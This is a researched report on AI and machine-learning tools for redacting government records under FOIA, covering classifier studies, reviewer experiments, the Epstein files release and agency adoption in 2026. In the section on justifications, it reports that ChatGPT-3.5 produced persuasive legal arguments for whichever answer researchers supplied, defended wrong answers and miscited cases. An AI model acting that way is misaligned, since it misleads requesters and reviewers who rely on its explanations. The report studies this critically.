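Researchers need to see exempt text to test a model on it, but agencies can't publish text that is still exempt. In *Providing More Efficient Access To Government Records*, Baron, Sayed and Oard (2020) avoided this problem by using memos and emails from the Clinton White House files of two domestic policy advisers, Cynthia Rice and Elena Kagan. A president can close records of confidential advice for up to 12 years, after which Exemption 5 no longer protects them.

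Baron marked each paragraph as exempt or releasable. A second FOIA lawyer independently marked one batch of 447 paragraphs from Kagan's files:

| | Second lawyer: releasable | Second lawyer: exempt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baron: releasable | 212 | 69 | 281 |
| Baron: exempt | 6 | 160 | 166 |
| Total | 218 | 229 | 447 |

They disagreed about 75 paragraphs, or 17%. Two people who marked paragraphs at random would still agree on some, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this:

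κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, 83%, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, 50%. Kappa is 0.67, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This overstates how well the lawyers agreed, because about 100 of the paragraphs seem to have been headers and signature blocks, which are easy to agree on. Without them, the lawyers disagreed on roughly 22% of the paragraphs.

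Many of the disputed paragraphs came from talking points, the notes that staff prepare before an official speaks in public. The law on whether agencies can withhold these notes is unsettled, so even careful labeling could not have produced a single right answer. In one 2018 ruling, a federal court protected talking points because comparing them with the speech could reveal the agency's deliberations. In another that year, a federal court warned that protecting them would put many important public statements beyond FOIA's reach.

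Disagreement like this limits how high any model can score in practice, as Voorhees found with relevance labels. If the second lawyer's labels count as correct and Baron is scored as if he were a model, his recall is 70% and his precision is 96%. Swapping their roles swaps the two figures, so F1, which combines recall and precision, is 81% either way.

The two lawyers then met and settled every dispute, deciding that 62 of the 75 paragraphs were exempt. An experienced FOIA lawyer had therefore at first been willing to release about 28% of the paragraphs that were finally labeled exempt. Their discussion may have brought out good reasons for withholding these paragraphs, but a model trained on the final labels learns only that they are exempt.

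The labels also overstate how much an agency could lawfully withhold, so a model that matched them perfectly would still over-redact. The lawyers did not apply the foreseeable-harm test, and they treated final documents as if they were drafts. They marked each paragraph as a whole, although the law may require an agency to release the factual part.

### What the first classifiers learned

Baron and colleagues trained three kinds of model on the paragraphs. One of the best was a support vector machine, which used counts of each word in a paragraph to find the boundary that best separated two groups of paragraphs.

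| Training and test files | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Both from Kagan's files, Baron's labels | 72% | 67% |
| Both from the batch that two lawyers labeled, agreed labels | 87% | 80% |
| Trained on Kagan's files, tested on Rice's | 83% | 44% |

The wrongful-withholding rate would be 20% on the second row and 56% on the third, where the model had to judge a different official's papers. The rate would be higher even though both officials worked on domestic policy and the same lawyer labeled both sets. An agency that tests a model on one office's records and then uses it in another could easily miss a change this large.

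This is probably because the models learned topics along with the language of advice. In one of the simpler models, the words that counted most toward an exemption included "option" and "think" but also "vouchers" and "accreditation". Words that counted against one included "radiation" and "prisoner". Kagan's files presumably contained a lot of advice about school vouchers, but nothing in the law makes a paragraph about vouchers more likely to be exempt.

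Keyword searching did worse. Before labeling anything, Baron had drawn up a list of words such as "recommendation", "proposal" and "candid". Searching Kagan's files for these words found only 32% of the exempt paragraphs, and nearly half of the paragraphs it returned were not exempt.

Headers and signature blocks had also made the task easier for the models. When the researchers removed these and tested a model on a different official's files or another lawyer's labels, it scored no better on F1 than marking every paragraph exempt, which would release nothing.

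### From paragraphs to sentences

The developers of the FOIA Assistant, a review tool that several federal agencies were testing in 2023, relabeled the Clinton papers sentence by sentence. They marked a sentence as deliberative only if it would read as advice or opinion on its own. "You could also announce that you will expand AmeriCorps" qualified, but a count of prisoners who might be receiving improper benefits did not.

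This makes the task easier for a model but less like the one the law sets. One memo listed an online math quiz for parents under the words "The president could:". Read alone, the description of the quiz looks factual, but in the memo it is a policy option. The opposite mistake is also possible, because a sentence that sounds like advice may be releasable if the agency later adopted it as policy.

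The developers tried three classifiers and gave the two older ones extra features, such as the number of adjectives and of words like "could" and "would". The best classifier was built on BERT, an early language model that they trained further on the labeled sentences. It had 71% recall and 73% precision, according to *To Redact, or not to Redact?* (Larooij and Graus, 2026), a later study that tested newer models on the same sentences.

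These scores come from about 4,500 sentences, of which 29% were deliberative. Both teams left out another batch because only 8% of its sentences were deliberative. If BERT made errors at the same rates on a batch like that, it would still find 71% of the deliberative sentences, but its precision would fall to about 37%, so nearly two-thirds of the sentences it flagged would be releasable. In many agency files, the share of deliberative sentences may be closer to 8% than to 29%.

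The FOIA Assistant looks for private information using name recognition, lists of names and number patterns. The developers gave no error rates for this part. FOIA specialists told them that finding private information requires judgment too, since not every address is private and a job title may need to be redacted along with the name.

### Newer language models

Larooij and Graus, at the University of Amsterdam, tested two language models in 2026, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Qwen is small enough to run on an agency's own computer, which matters because agencies often cannot send unreviewed records to an outside company. Gemini is an inexpensive commercial model that runs on Google's servers. Neither needed training on labeled sentences, although some of the eight prompting methods included five examples.

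The following counts, calculated from the published recall and precision, show what the choice of method would mean for the 1,291 deliberative and roughly 3,200 other sentences:

| Method | Deliberative sentences missed | Other sentences wrongly flagged | Share of flags that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on the labels | 370 | 340 | 27% |
| Qwen, simple question | 700 | 240 | 29% |
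| Qwen, three-step vote | 770 | 160 | 23% |
| Qwen, written reasoning and hard examples | 260 | 870 | 46% |
| Gemini, simple question | 250 | 840 | 45% |

In the vote, Qwen answered once, then again after seeing its first answer, and a third time if the two differed. In the reasoning method, it first considered whether the decision was still open and whether the sentence expressed an opinion. The reasoning method wrongly flagged more than five times as many sentences as the vote. Changing the prompt had much the same effect as changing a threshold, but nobody could tell from reading the prompt how much text it would withhold.

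Larooij and Graus favored the reasoning method because they consider a missed redaction worse than an unnecessary one. They ranked the methods by recall and by F2, a score that gives recall twice the weight of precision:

F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

The reasoning method had an F2 of 0.73. But a program that blacked out every sentence would have 100% recall and 29% precision, for an F2 of 0.67, which is higher than six of the eight Qwen methods scored. F2 may be reasonable for a tool that only flags sentences for a reviewer, but an agency that used it to choose an automatic redaction tool would be rewarding over-redaction.

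Larger models would probably do better, particularly if they could read the whole document and related files. In this experiment, the models tested received one sentence at a time and only had to decide whether it was deliberative, so the results do not show whether any model can judge foreseeable harm.

The two models also appear to have relied heavily on style. Sentences that every method classified as deliberative more often combined a first-person word with a verb of opinion, as in "I think we should". This is a sensible clue, but an official can also give advice in the passive voice or use opinion wording to state a fact, as in "I believe the meeting is on Tuesday".

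Researchers still often treat past official decisions as correct. *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification* (2026) uses more than 100,000 leaked US diplomatic cables and calls their original classification markings "uniquely reliable". Trained officials applied those markings, but Souza and colleagues had found hundreds of wrong labels in a similar collection ten years earlier.

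### Justifications on demand

A language model can also explain why a passage is exempt. Baron has proposed that agencies use such explanations in their reply letters, after lawyers check any cases the explanations cite. His evidence comes from a 2023 experiment in which he, Rollings and Oard tested ChatGPT-3.5 on 1,719 paragraphs of the Clinton papers, reported in *Using ChatGPT for the FOIA Exemption 5 Deliberative Process Privilege*.

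ChatGPT-3.5 was a poor classifier. With the best of five prompts, it found 65% of the exempt paragraphs with 53% precision, even when an answer such as "likely exempt" counted as a yes. An older classifier had found 69% with 72% precision on the same collection. ChatGPT-3.5 is now obsolete, but its explanations point to a problem that better accuracy would not remove.

One White House memo set out two options for compensating uranium miners with lung cancer. When researchers asked ChatGPT whether the text was exempt, it wrote that the first option was a final decision and therefore releasable, while the second was a recommendation and therefore exempt. Both were proposals. When the researchers told it that both options were exempt, it produced a fluent legal argument for withholding them. It also argued for releasing them, citing two court cases, when told that both were merely factual.

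When the researchers supplied a wrong answer, ChatGPT defended it in most cases and occasionally rejected it. It also usually stated its conclusion in the first sentence, before its reasons. Because the model generates each word from the prompt and the words before it, reasons that come after the conclusion cannot have produced it. Newer models can write out their reasoning first, as Qwen did in the Amsterdam experiment, but Larooij and Graus warn that a plausible explanation may still be wrong.

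Baron and colleagues compared ChatGPT's explanations with real agency letters. The closest match was a 2023 letter from the Department of Homeland Security, which described the privilege in general terms without connecting it to the withheld records. ChatGPT's explanations were about as good as the letter, but that is a low standard, since judges rejected similarly general reasons from the FBI in the impersonation case.

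The researchers reported that ChatGPT invented no cases and never gave a completely wrong account of what a court had decided, but two of their examples suggest otherwise. One answer attributed *Coastal States*, a D.C. Circuit ruling, to the Supreme Court. Another cited *Milner v. Department of the Navy* for a holding about Exemption 5, although that case concerned Exemption 2. If a FOIA lawyer looking for such errors missed these, a busy reviewer or a requester without a lawyer would probably miss them too.

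Better explanations could help requesters. If a letter says that a decision was still open in March, a reporter can check that claim. But Baron and colleagues note that requesters use the legal reasons in a letter to decide whether an appeal is worth the effort, so a persuasive justification for a wrongful withholding may stop someone from contesting it. A vague or recycled explanation can now alert a requester or judge that nobody thought hard about the passage. They would lose that warning if a model could write a polished paragraph for every redaction at almost no cost.

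An agency could reduce this risk by having the reviewer record a short reason before the model drafts anything. It could also ask the model to argue for release. If that argument is just as convincing, its argument for withholding is poor evidence that the redaction is right.

### How suggestions change reviewers' decisions

Agencies usually say that a person will check the model's suggestions. McDonald, Macdonald and Ounis tested how much such suggestions help. They recruited eight people with a background in politics or international relations, gave them an hour of training and asked them to search real British government documents for personal details and for material that could harm international relations. Government reviewers had already labeled the documents.

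Each participant reviewed three batches of 20 documents, with five sensitive documents in each batch. One batch came without suggestions. In another, the suggestions were about as accurate as those of real classifiers at the time, missing two of the five sensitive documents and wrongly flagging three of the other 15. In the third, every suggestion matched the government reviewer's label. The participants did not know how accurate the suggestions were.

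| Suggestions | Sensitive documents found | Other documents wrongly marked sensitive | Share of "sensitive" decisions that were wrong | Words read per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 32% | 75% | 151 |
| Partly accurate | 58% | 20% | 51% | 260 |
| Always correct | 85% | 23% | 44% | 244 |

Suggestions made people faster and more accurate, and the partly accurate ones reduced both kinds of error. This is the best evidence here for AI assistance. But even with perfect suggestions, the government reviewers considered 44% of the documents that participants marked sensitive to be releasable.

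When the suggestions were partly accurate, the participants' average accuracy was almost the same as the classifier's. They may have mostly followed it, but they did not always do so, since they rejected some suggestions in the batch where all were correct. The published averages do not show which of the classifier's mistakes they caught.

The researchers also made up confidence scores for the classifier and showed them on the screen. Participants agreed with the classifier somewhat more when its score was high, but the differences between individual confidence levels were too small to rule out chance. Higher scores did not make participants faster.

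Without help, the participants did no better than chance when both kinds of document are weighted equally. Professional reviewers would presumably start from a higher level and gain less. The government labels were also imperfect, because only one person had judged each document. In an earlier test with 150 documents, pairs of expert reviewers agreed with a kappa of 0.55, lower than that of the two lawyers in the Clinton study.

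### Which mistakes people correct

Automation bias could affect leaks and over-redactions differently. A reviewer can reject a suggestion that a document is safe after finding just one sensitive detail, but has to be satisfied that nothing in it needs protection before rejecting a suggestion that it is sensitive. The reviewer may also be blamed if that second judgment is wrong.

The Glasgow figures fit this, though weakly. In the batch where every suggestion was correct, participants overruled 27 of 120 "not sensitive" suggestions (23%) but only 6 of 40 "sensitive" ones (15%). They read 16% more slowly when rejecting a "sensitive" suggestion than when marking documents "not sensitive" without help. They read only 3% more slowly when rejecting a "not sensitive" suggestion than when marking documents "sensitive" without help. With eight participants, all of these differences could be due to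 chance.

The Glasgow software may also have discouraged careless withholding. To mark a document sensitive, participants were supposed to highlight the sensitive text and write a comment. The FOIA Assistant highlights the text itself, and the reviewer can accept one suggestion by pressing the space bar or a whole list by clicking "Redact All". This saves time when a telephone number appears 200 times, but it makes a wrong redaction easier to approve than in the experiment. The highlighting does show the reviewer each proposed redaction, whereas a name the tool missed looks like ordinary text.

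*Assessing the Impact of Automated Document Classification Decisions on Human Decision-Making* (Stites, Howell and Baxley, 2023) reports a later experiment at Sandia National Laboratories, in which 14 people who review documents for classified information as part of their job read short excerpts about a weapon system. Each excerpt came with a correct classification suggestion, a wrong one or none. When a machine-learning tool wrongly labeled a classified excerpt "unclassified" and listed the terms behind its score, reviewers' accuracy on classified excerpts fell by 25% compared with having no suggestion. The same error from another tool, which gave no explanation, caused no significant drop. The explanations may therefore have made the errors more convincing.

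Wrong "classified" suggestions slowed the reviewers who correctly rejected them, as in Glasgow. But the accuracy results for each type of suggestion cover only classified excerpts, so they do not show how often reviewers accepted a wrong suggestion to withhold. In a second experiment, seven reviewers read full documents of up to 113 pages. Correct suggestions on classified documents doubled their accuracy and cut their time by 42%. Every suggestion on an unclassified document was correct, so this experiment could not test over-withholding.

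Stites and colleagues designed their experiment for national security, where a leak can be disastrous. Seven reviewers are also too few for firm conclusions. To test human review for FOIA, researchers would need to insert equal numbers of wrong redactions and wrong releases into realistic files and count how many of each the reviewers corrected. None of these experiments did that, so they do not show whether agencies can rely on human review to catch over-redactions.

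### Consistency and partial release

Supporters of AI review can fairly reply that human reviewers are inconsistent, like the state archivist whose two reviews of the same records differed, and that they get worse when tired. A model can apply the same rule to every page and treat two copies of the same email alike. If the rule is wrong, an auditor who finds the mistake once can have it corrected everywhere.

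Language models can be inconsistent when they apply exemptions. ChatGPT-3.5 gave opposite answers about two options in the same memo. It also called 27% of paragraphs exempt or probably exempt, but 36% of the same paragraphs when the words "Explain your reasoning" were added to the question. An agency could use the same prompt and model version every time, but it would still have to decide which wording was right.

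Consistent decisions are not necessarily correct. Without suggestions, the Glasgow participants agreed with one another almost as much as a group of expert reviewers had in an earlier test, but their decisions matched the expert labels no better than chance. None of these studies tested whether a model or a person is more consistent when judging the same passages twice, so it is plausible but unproven that models are more consistent.

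Models may be most useful for checking consistency after people have finished reviewing. Baron and colleagues suggest training a classifier on all the decisions in a review and using it to find those that don't fit the pattern. This could reveal wrongful withholdings as well as wrongful releases, if someone checks the unusual decisions of both kinds. As with the 1970s cables, the classifier would miss mistakes that reviewers made every time.

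The argument about partial release is stronger. Baron and colleagues write that reviewers should ideally decide line by line but, for lack of time, often decide on whole documents at first and on paragraphs only after an appeal. If a memo has 100 sentences, 29 of them deliberative, and a hurried reviewer withholds all of it, the public loses 71 releasable sentences. At the error rates from the Amsterdam test, Qwen's reasoning method would wrongly hide about 19 of those 71 and miss about six deliberative sentences. BERT would make about eight errors of each kind.

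Even a mediocre model could therefore release far more of that memo than the hurried reviewer did, though it might well release less than a reviewer who had time to read it line by line. To learn whether a model improves disclosure, an agency has to compare what the model would release with what its own staff currently release, and the comparison has to include documents that staff withhold in full.

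## The release of the Epstein files, 2025 to 2026

In the winter of 2025 to 2026, more than 500 Justice Department employees reviewed millions of pages about Jeffrey Epstein, a financier who sexually abused underage girls and died in jail in 2019 while awaiting trial. The department published nearly 3.5 million of those pages. Some exposed victims' names, and others hid words that could not have identified anyone. By late November 2026, the public still could not tell which redactions, if any, software had made.

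### What the Act required

President Trump signed the Epstein Files Transparency Act on November 19, 2025, after Congress passed it almost unanimously. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026), from a lawsuit over the release, sets out its terms. The attorney general had 30 days to publish the department's unclassified records about Epstein, his accomplice Ghislaine Maxwell, and people and organizations linked to them. The department could withhold or redact only material that:

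- identifies victims, or comes from medical and similar personal files whose release would clearly invade their privacy
- contains child sexual abuse material
- would jeopardize an active investigation or prosecution, and then only narrowly and temporarily
- shows death, physical abuse or injury
- is properly classified

The Act forbids redactions made to protect anyone from embarrassment, reputational harm or political trouble. For every redaction, the department must publish a written justification in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and send it to Congress.

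These grounds are narrower than FOIA's exemptions, so a redaction that would be routine under FOIA could be an over-redaction under the Act. FOIA often protects the privacy of people who merely appear in an investigative file, while the Act has no obvious equivalent for people who are not victims. The Act also does not mention the deliberative process privilege, and it expressly requires the release of internal memos about whom to charge. The department nevertheless redacted or withheld about 200,000 pages under that privilege and two others that protect lawyers' work and advice, citing Supreme Court precedent.

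### A thousand pages a day

The department missed the deadline. On December 19, Todd Blanche (2025), then deputy attorney general, told Congress that the department was releasing hundreds of thousands of pages that day. emptywheel's *The Most Complex Friday Night News Dump, Ever?* quotes his description of the first review, in which 187 national security lawyers read the files and 25 others checked their work. It also points out that he did not mention a larger FBI review in March 2025. After the December release, the department still had more than two million documents to review, so it brought in hundreds more reviewers.

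The U.S. Department of Justice's *Attorney Review Protocol for Epstein Files* (2026), dated January 4, lists the steps each reviewer had to follow. The reviewer first tagged a document as responsive, non-responsive, duplicate, foreign-language or unreadable. For responsive documents, the reviewer then added subject tags, typed in the name of every official or politically exposed person, compared other names with a confidential list of victims, marked the redactions and selected the grounds for them. The review platform highlighted names on the victim list. The protocol warned that this highlighting could miss misspelled names and mark people who were not victims, and did not work on images or Excel files.

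Reviewers were expected to get through 1,000 pages a day, or about 29 seconds a page over eight hours. More than two-thirds of the 232 people assigned from the Criminal Division missed that target, according to an unnamed source in Bloomberg Law's *DOJ’s Epstein Files Staffing Surge Beset by ‘Very Rocky Start’* (2026). Those who missed it may well have been the more careful reviewers. The division's head, Tysen Duva, told staff that together they had reviewed more than 200,000 pages on January 8, or roughly 860 each if all 232 were working. *DOJ pleads with lawyers to get through ‘grind’ of Epstein files*, by CNN's Polantz, quotes an email in which Duva welcomed "aggressive overachievers" and told everyone else to reach 1,000.

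The U.S. Department of Justice described its quality checks in a January 30 letter to Congress, *Epstein Files Transparency Act* (2026). Forty experienced lawyers rechecked samples of the first reviewers' work and reported common errors, including over-redactions, back to them. If those samples were random, the department could have used them to estimate how often it wrongly withheld material, but the letter does not include a sample size, selection method or error rate.

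Most of the other checks were meant to catch information that should have been redacted but wasn't. Lawyers in New York searched the most sensitive files for victims' names, and lawyers in Florida reviewed theirs in three stages. The department wrote in its letter that "virtually all" of the reviewers' time went into protecting victims. It also set up an email inbox where victims could report problems. The letter mentions no similar inbox for readers who thought a redaction was unjustified.

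### Names exposed and words hidden

The largest release, on January 30, still exposed many victims. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Epstein files latest* (2026), it included names, email addresses and nude photos that showed the faces of potential victims. Lawyers told a New York judge that the release had turned the lives of nearly 100 victims "upside down". The department withdrew thousands of documents and media files within three days. The victims' lawyers traced the first exposures to the December 20 release, so later checks had not fixed the problem in the six weeks between the two releases.

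The same releases contained redactions made for no apparent reason. Readers found the word "don't" blacked out, and names hidden in one copy of a document but visible in another. The department had expected such inconsistencies. In its January letter, it explained that victims' lawyers supplied more names partway through the review, and that it stopped redacting some people once it concluded they were not victims. Reviewers did not correct every page they had already finished. A reader who finds mismatched copies can therefore tell that something went wrong, but not whether one copy reveals a victim's name or the other hides a name that should be public.

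Other redactions followed deliberate rules. Reviewers had to cover the face of every woman except Maxwell and well-known public figures, because they could not tell from a picture who was a victim. The department applied this rule even to videos that looked like commercial pornography. Under the protocol, reviewers also had to treat written descriptions of sexual abuse as child sexual abuse material, although the federal definition that Congress cited covers visual depictions. They also had to hide the names of most government employees, which the department considered necessary under other federal privacy law. The rule about faces is easy to defend because one mistake could publicly expose a victim, but hiding the names of prosecutors and agents is harder to reconcile with the Act.

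The release contained many leaks and many over-redactions, so just lowering the threshold for redaction would not have fixed both. The reviewers needed to distinguish victims' names from other text more accurately, which would have required more time, better tools or a complete list of victims at the start.

In a separate failure that attracted a lot of attention, readers could recover the text under some black boxes in the December files by copying and pasting it. This happens when someone draws a box over text without deleting what is underneath. It is a mistake in producing the file and does not show whether the decision to redact was right.

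Readers could see where published pages had been redacted, but not which documents had been left out. The department collected more than six million pages and published nearly 3.5 million, attributing the difference to duplicates and overcollection. That may explain most of the gap, but Rye (2026), in *The Justice Department Wrote Down How to Make the Epstein Files Disappear*, points out that documents tagged duplicate or non-responsive got no redactions and therefore needed no published justification. The protocol told reviewers to tag victims' school records as non-responsive, though they could have withheld them under the Act's privacy ground. Tagging the records this way protected the victims equally well but left no redactions for the public to count.

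Rye assumes that most of the unpublished pages were set aside this way, but the department has not given totals for each tag. It could publish those totals without exposing anyone. It could also check a random sample of the unpublished pages for responsive documents, as lawyers do in an elusion test.

### Lawmakers read the hidden text

On the day of the January release, the department offered to let members of Congress read the published files without redactions, subject to confidentiality rules. The Act's main sponsors, California Democrat Khanna and Kentucky Republican Massie, wrote the same day to request access, citing concerns about the scope and consistency of the redactions (Khanna and Massie, 2026).

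In February, soon after lawmakers gained access to the files, the department removed redactions from documents they had flagged as naming possible co-conspirators, according to the Washington Examiner. Khanna read several of the newly visible names on the House floor and said they belonged to powerful men whose identities had been concealed. The department replied that four of the men had no apparent connection to Epstein. Investigators in New York had put the four in a photo lineup years earlier.

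The lawmakers had read the hidden names but did not know why the names were in the file. A note beside each redaction, such as "photo lineup, no known connection", would probably have prevented the mistake. The department's original decision to hide the names is harder to judge. The men's privacy would have been a strong reason to withhold the names under FOIA, but this Act bars redactions for reputational harm, so the department may have had no right to hide them.

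On February 14, the department sent Congress the report that the Act required. The report summarized the redactions across 3.5 million pages, and the legal basis for them, in four paragraphs. The department also stated in the report that it had not withheld or redacted anything because of embarrassment, reputational harm or political sensitivity.

That statement may be true, and nobody has published evidence that disproves it. A redaction without a valid ground can be an honest mistake, and a hurried review of this size would produce thousands of such mistakes. But readers can't test the statement from the redacted pages, because a name hidden to spare someone embarrassment looks the same as one hidden by accident.

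The earlier FBI review has added to the suspicion. Gill (2026), whose company sued for the FBI's redaction training videos, reports in *MSW Media has Obtained Descriptions of NINE Epstein Files Redaction Training Videos* that the FBI is withholding nine of them and that two taught agents how to flag files for supervisors. Her sources told her that the flagged files included ones that named Trump. A record of what happened to the flagged files would be among the best ways to test the department's statement, because flagging a file does not prove that a supervisor hid anything in it.

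### Phang v. Blanche

Katie Phang, a lawyer and journalist who covers the Epstein case, sued Blanche on April 27, 2026. In her *Epstein Complaint* (2026), she asked the court to make the department produce everything the Act covers, remove the unlawful redactions and explain the rest. A month later she sought quick action on a shorter list:

- the hidden names of senders and recipients in eight emails with Epstein
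- the hidden names of possible co-conspirators in two department documents
- FBI notes of interviews with a woman who accuses Trump of assaulting her when she was about 13, which he denies
- the foreign-language documents, which the department had not reviewed
- the published justifications for redactions, known in the case as the redaction log

Judge Emmet Sullivan granted Phang's request on June 25. The department had argued that she had no right to sue and could use FOIA instead, but it had not answered her claims that it was violating the Act, so Sullivan treated them as conceded. The ruling is a serious defeat for the department but weak evidence about the redactions, because Sullivan did not base it on a review of the hidden names.

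He also rejected FOIA as an adequate alternative. Phang would probably have faced FOIA's broader exemptions, and she could not have obtained a redaction log through FOIA because it does not require agencies to create new records. Two letters to another requester supported his view, because the department had written in them that the Act produced a broader and less redacted release than FOIA would have.

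The department had until early July to remove the disputed redactions or explain them. It released nothing more and defended its redactions as appropriate, according to ABC News' *DOJ declines to turn over additional Epstein files, says redactions were appropriate* (2026). In its 17-page response, the department asked for 60 days to consider an appeal if Sullivan ordered further releases, according to the Washington Examiner's *DOJ defends withholding more Epstein files, seeks 60-day extension from judge*. The department had withdrawn the leaked files within days, but five months after the release it was still contesting about a dozen records that Phang considered over-redacted or wrongly withheld.

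The Dispute Index's *Phang v. Blanche* (2026) follows the case into the autumn. The department said it had skipped the foreign-language files because first-level reviewers could not tell whether they were responsive. On September 16, Sullivan rejected that excuse and gave the department eight days to report that a review was underway, but he refused to hold Blanche in contempt, calling that premature. The department appealed this order and the June one. On October 1 it also asked Sullivan to decide the case in its favor, arguing that the Act does not require it to produce foreign-language documents and that Phang cannot sue. On October 28 the D.C. Circuit declined to pause the review because starting it would not irreparably harm the department. Sullivan's order does not require the department to release the documents.

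Phang has also asked for a special master to oversee the department's compliance. A master with access to the hidden text could check a random sample of redactions and measure how many were wrong. The emails Phang contested cannot be used to estimate an error rate because they are few and were not chosen at random.

### What is known about the software

The first report that AI had helped redact the files came from a local news site in Massachusetts. *DOJ AI Tools Lead Epstein Files Redactions* (Keough, 2025) cites unnamed federal prosecutors in several districts. They said the Justice Department had searched nearly all the Epstein documents with aiWare, a set of AI tools from Veritone, together with an in-house program called the Intelligent Records Consolidation Tool. They added that both tools often failed on large collections, and that dozens of lawyers were checking "AI-powered redactions"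 for errors.

Keough's report is more credible because it relies on several insiders in different offices rather than one, but it leaves important gaps. Searching documents is different from redacting them, and Keough does not identify a particular redaction that either tool made. The department document he quotes concerns the transcription of phone calls. The department's letter of January 30 described "manual review", which could still be accurate if software had found the documents or suggested redactions that people then approved.

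In November 2026, the department filed a declaration in Phang's case in which its chief technology officer instead identified the review software as Everlaw, a commercial platform for sorting and redacting legal documents. According to Raw Story's *DOJ’s 'egregious' Jeffrey Epstein redactions flagged by legal expert* (2026), the filings also described a second round of review and included instructions for applying redactions in batches, changing them and removing them. Everlaw offers generative AI, but Raw Story found it unclear whether the reviewers had used it.

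Michael Popok, a trial lawyer who hosts a legal podcast, went further, announcing the filing under the title *DOJ SLIPS UP and ADMITS it used Translation and AI Software* (Legal AF, 2026). In the summary below the title, he claimed only that Everlaw has a translation feature, which the department "likely used" on the foreign-language files. A week later he again called this probable, according to Raw Story's *Buried detail in Trump DOJ’s Epstein declaration renders it 'worthless'* (2026). He also argued that the declaration was worthless because the officer had not sworn it under penalty of perjury, although the earlier reports had called it sworn.

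The department has thus admitted to using Everlaw, but its use of the translation feature is Popok's inference. If reviewers could have translated documents in bulk with software they already had, the department's claim that it could not practicably sort foreign-language files looks much weaker, whether or not they did so.

Everlaw's AI features were at least available inside the department. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Privacy Impact Assessment for the DOJ Everlaw Platform* (2026), approved on January 9 during the Epstein review, describes an AI assistant that can extract text, faces, locations and keywords from uploaded files. The platform can also use reviewers' actions to predict which documents are relevant, as TAR does. The assessment covers the department's general use of the platform for investigations and lawsuits, so it does not show which features the Epstein reviewers turned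 on.

An inference about software from the blacked-out "don't" could easily be wrong. A search for someone called "Don T." would match "don't" if it ignored apostrophes, so an automatic match is plausible. But that would require only a crude text search and a reviewer who applied the result to a whole batch, without any AI. A tired person could also have put the box over the wrong word.

### What a log of each redaction would add

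Phang's example of a bad redaction is Epstein's own email address. The protocol told reviewers to redact Epstein's Social Security number and phone numbers and nothing else, "including his email addresses". Someone or something hid the address anyway. This looks like an error under the department's own rules, and it could have arisen in at least five ways:

| Possible origin | What is known | Where to look for the same mistake |
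|---|---|---|
| Whoever supplied the document | The department kept redactions that were already on documents from third parties | Other documents from that source |
| A reviewer working by hand | Reviewers marked redactions with the platform's tool | The same reviewer's other pages |
| A batch redaction | Reviewers had instructions for redacting in batches | Every page in the batch |
| A later check | Teams in New York and Florida added redactions to protect victims | Other pages the same team checked |
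| An AI feature | The platform offers AI, but its use for these redactions is unconfirmed | Every page the feature processed |

A log of each redaction's origin would show which it was. It would record whether a person or a program proposed the redaction, which search term or rule was involved, who approved it and when. If a batch rule for email addresses had ignored the exception for Epstein, the department could quickly find and reverse every redaction from that rule. Without the log, a reader who finds one wrong redaction has to search millions of pages for the others.

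The justifications that the Act requires would not fill this gap, because they give only the legal ground for a redaction, such as a victim's privacy. That ground would be the same whether a lawyer had considered the passage or a program had matched a string of letters. If the department recorded both the legal ground and the method for each redaction, an auditor could draw separate samples of redactions made by hand, in batches or with AI, and compare the error rates. The comparison would show whether software had made over-redaction worse, which nobody outside the department can tell from the published files.

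The department may be able to reconstruct some of this. According to its privacy assessment, the platform holds user names, access times and the searches people ran. The department's inspector general, who in April 2026 announced an audit of its compliance with the Act, is better placed than any journalist to request these records. Phang has so far received much less. Sullivan had ordered the department to file the official record of its decisions by December 1. In late November, Popok told his listeners that the record was a page and a half long and consisted mostly of public laws, court filings and a couple of short memos.

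A redaction log can endanger victims if it repeats their names, and reviewers on a case like this have good reason to fear harassment. The department could avoid both problems by publishing a code for each reviewer and a category for each redaction, while keeping the full log for courts and auditors. It would have to record the origin of each redaction during the review, as some proposed rules for government AI would require, because reviewers cannot reliably remember months later why they blacked out a particular word.

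## AI redaction tools in US agencies in 2026

On September 26, 2026, the Washington Post reported that four federal departments were buying, building or already using AI to help process FOIA requests. Yildirim (2026), in *Trump Admin Is Reportedly Giving FOIA Requests an AI Makeover*, summarizes the investigation for the technology site Gizmodo. 24matins' *L’IA va aider l’État américain à noircir ses documents* (2026) adds some detail about the tools:

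| Department | Tool | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security (Customs and Border Protection) | AI tools from Google | Suggest what to redact |
| Interior | Tools from Microsoft | Find messages that attorney-client privilege may cover |
| Justice | aiWARE, from Veritone | Redact video |
| Health and Human Services (HHS) | FRED, in development with an unnamed contractor | Help process FOIA requests |

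Yildirim said employees still review whatever the AI recommends. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which is part of HHS, told the Post that it was exploring limited uses of AI.

The Google tools probably affect the most people. The Department of Homeland Security planned to use them on more than 10% of its FOIA requests by the end of September. 24matins puts this at 100,000 to 140,000 documents, but the figure is more likely the number of requests, since the department received about a million in fiscal 2025. Many people ask Customs and Border Protection for records of their own border crossings. The privacy exemptions don't justify withholding a requester's own details from them, so a tool that hid every name and passport number would black out much of what these requesters wanted.

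Interior's tools could also wrongly flag many emails as privileged if they rely heavily on lawyers' names. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential messages that seek or give legal advice, so copying a lawyer on an email about a meeting room does not make it privileged. In video, a tool may blur the face of an official whose conduct prompted the request, along with bystanders' faces, unless someone tells it not to.

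### What agencies report about their own use

Agencies that receive more than 50 requests a year must send the attorney general an annual Chief FOIA Officer report. According to MuckRock's *Two years of government reports hint at future of AI in FOIA*, the government has asked agencies since 2023 to say in these reports whether they use technology to automate searches or redactions. In the same question, it invites them to estimate the time and money saved, but not the number of mistakes.

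In its 2026 report, HHS describes several projects. The secretary's office was testing a language model to determine whether records are responsive and which exemptions apply. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services was building a separate tool for three exemptions: confidential business information, personal privacy and privacy in law enforcement records. The National Institutes of Health had licensed software that tracks and blurs a face throughout a video, and staff can review six videos at once. HHS expected the language model to shorten response times and reduce its backlog but did not estimate by how much. It promised that qualified FOIA staff would test and review all AI output.

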